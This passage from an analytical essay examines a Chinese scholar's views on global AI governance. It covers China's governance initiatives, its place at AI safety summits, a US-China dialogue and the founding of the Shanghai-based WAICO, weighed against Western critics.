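In the article Liang cites Xi's October 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative as an example of China's support for multilateral governance. In CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), his fellow vice dean Xiao Qian calls the initiative the "normative foundation" for later Chinese proposals and says it stresses fairness, inclusiveness and international cooperation. China followed it with a capacity-building plan in 2024 and a global action plan in July 2025. In Zhang and Chen's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (2025), Liang told the Global Times that the action plan would let more developing countries and smaller companies take part in AI innovation, and called it "a fair sharing of development opportunities".

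He was most specific in September 2025, when China Daily asked him about the new AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, which is about using AI in ordinary sectors. Liang went through its priorities: public well-being, technology, industry, culture and talent. He argued that past industrial revolutions succeeded because people adopted inventions widely, and that China could share its experience of adopting AI widely. He also pointed out that developers train many systems on English-language data, which leaves other languages and cultures poorly represented. In Xue's People's Daily conversation, the interviewer gave the example of an Ethiopian representative who had found Chinese AI useful because it supported Amharic.

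Liang called the initiative a "public good". It was still a proposal then, and its value depended on what China would pay for. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that in July 2026 Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI application centres with six regional and international groups, and access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system. The training comes to about eight places a year for each of the 118 countries in the UN's count. Mao Li writes that more than 40 countries already use MAZU, so it is unclear how much of that offer is new.

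Liang's comments on the broader Global Governance Initiative are vaguer. On the CGTN programme in the autumn of 2025, he named diverging national interests and rapid technological change as the main obstacles to governing AI. He said the initiative could help build a system "not about winners or losers", but gave no example of a dispute it would resolve.

At the Barcelona conference in April 2026, he said that open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, can promote inclusive innovation but also need stronger governance, according to I-AIIG. In September 2025 he had said only that advanced generative models should remain "a shared resource". His call for governance brings him closer to recognizing a problem with the zoo comparison, which is that a developer cannot restrain copies that strangers run. I-AIIG doesn't specify what stronger governance would involve. Kendra Schaefer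 of Trivium China expects tougher testing before release in China, and writes in the DigiChina forum that the dangers of open release grow as the models improve.

Liang also said that China and Europe complement each other in autonomous driving and healthcare, and called for more dialogue on standards. This is probably the most practical of his proposals. As an example of how it can work, 富 describes how the Swiss firm SGS certified Huawei in March 2026 against an international standard for managing AI, so a foreign customer does not have to rely on a Chinese regulator's word. The certificate covers how Huawei manages AI and does not prove that any particular product is safe. Politics could still hinder cooperation, as three German car-making states have asked Berlin and Brussels for more protection of industry, according to CISS, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy.

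### Have other countries excluded China?

China has been only partly included in top-level talks on AI safety since 2023. The British government invited it to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and China signed the declaration there. Liang said four months later that the summit must involve China, though it already had. But on the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with AI companies on testing new models.

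At the Paris summit in February 2025, days after Liang's article appeared, China signed the declaration, while the United States and the UK refused to. Chinese universities and research institutes also launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the summit, as a counterpart to the Western safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees it as a possible channel for work on shared catastrophic risks.

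Liang's complaint is stronger in science. Xinhua reports that in March 2026 a leading AI conference barred certain Chinese scholars from submitting papers, citing an American sanctions list. The China Association for Science and Technology and several Chinese societies responded with a boycott. In their April initiative, which Liang discussed in the press, the 16 societies then condemned "exclusive 'small circles'". The ban supports his complaint, although the boycott also reduces contact between the two research communities.

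The United States and China held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for two years. During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to open a new government dialogue, and press reports said the first session would take place in mid-September. Xiao Qian argued in Foreign Policy that the dialogue could help both sides manage shared risks and build confidence in technical matters, though it would not end their rivalry. CISS and the Brookings Institution had laid some groundwork by holding 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019. The agreement weakens the claim that the United States simply shuts China out, and it offers the best chance to test Liang's Cold War comparison in practice.

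### WAICO and the charge of influence-seeking

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that it stands outside the UN system, though Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

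Schaefer considers WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and a way to draw the Global South towards Chinese technology. China's earlier attempts to found such bodies achieved little, she writes, but this offer is more attractive because poorer countries can't afford the best American models and resent rules they had no part in writing. She wants to see a broader range of members before she believes it is gaining ground. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, doubts that Beijing would put its promises of diversity above its political preferences. For example, she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build its own language model.

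Xue calls the idea that WAICO might replace the UN a "complete misconception". He sees the UN, with its 193 members, as the source of legitimacy, while WAICO will turn shared ideas into action. Mao Li describes WAICO as an open platform that draws no ideological lines. Xue also says Chinese companies may deploy AI systems and build infrastructure in the countries China helps, and will find opportunities for growth there. This nearly concedes Schaefer's point about technology, although Xue presents it as a benefit to both sides.

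Both descriptions can be true, since a government in Africa may get cheap models and useful training from WAICO while China gains customers and allies. The critics' case would be much stronger if members had to use Chinese systems, or if China could block rules that the others wanted. If the group were made up mostly of China's partners, it could also face the objection that Liang raises against Western circles.

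Liang appears to have published nothing on WAICO. He praised China's action plan to the Global Times the day after Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025, but the newspaper does not quote him on the proposal. Two days after the signing, he moderated a roundtable where one panellist, Zhang Jian, spoke about WAICO's environmental aims, but neither I-AIIG nor 富 reports any comment from Liang on the organisation. His view would be useful because in 2025 he asked for a mechanism within the UN framework, and China has now built one outside it.
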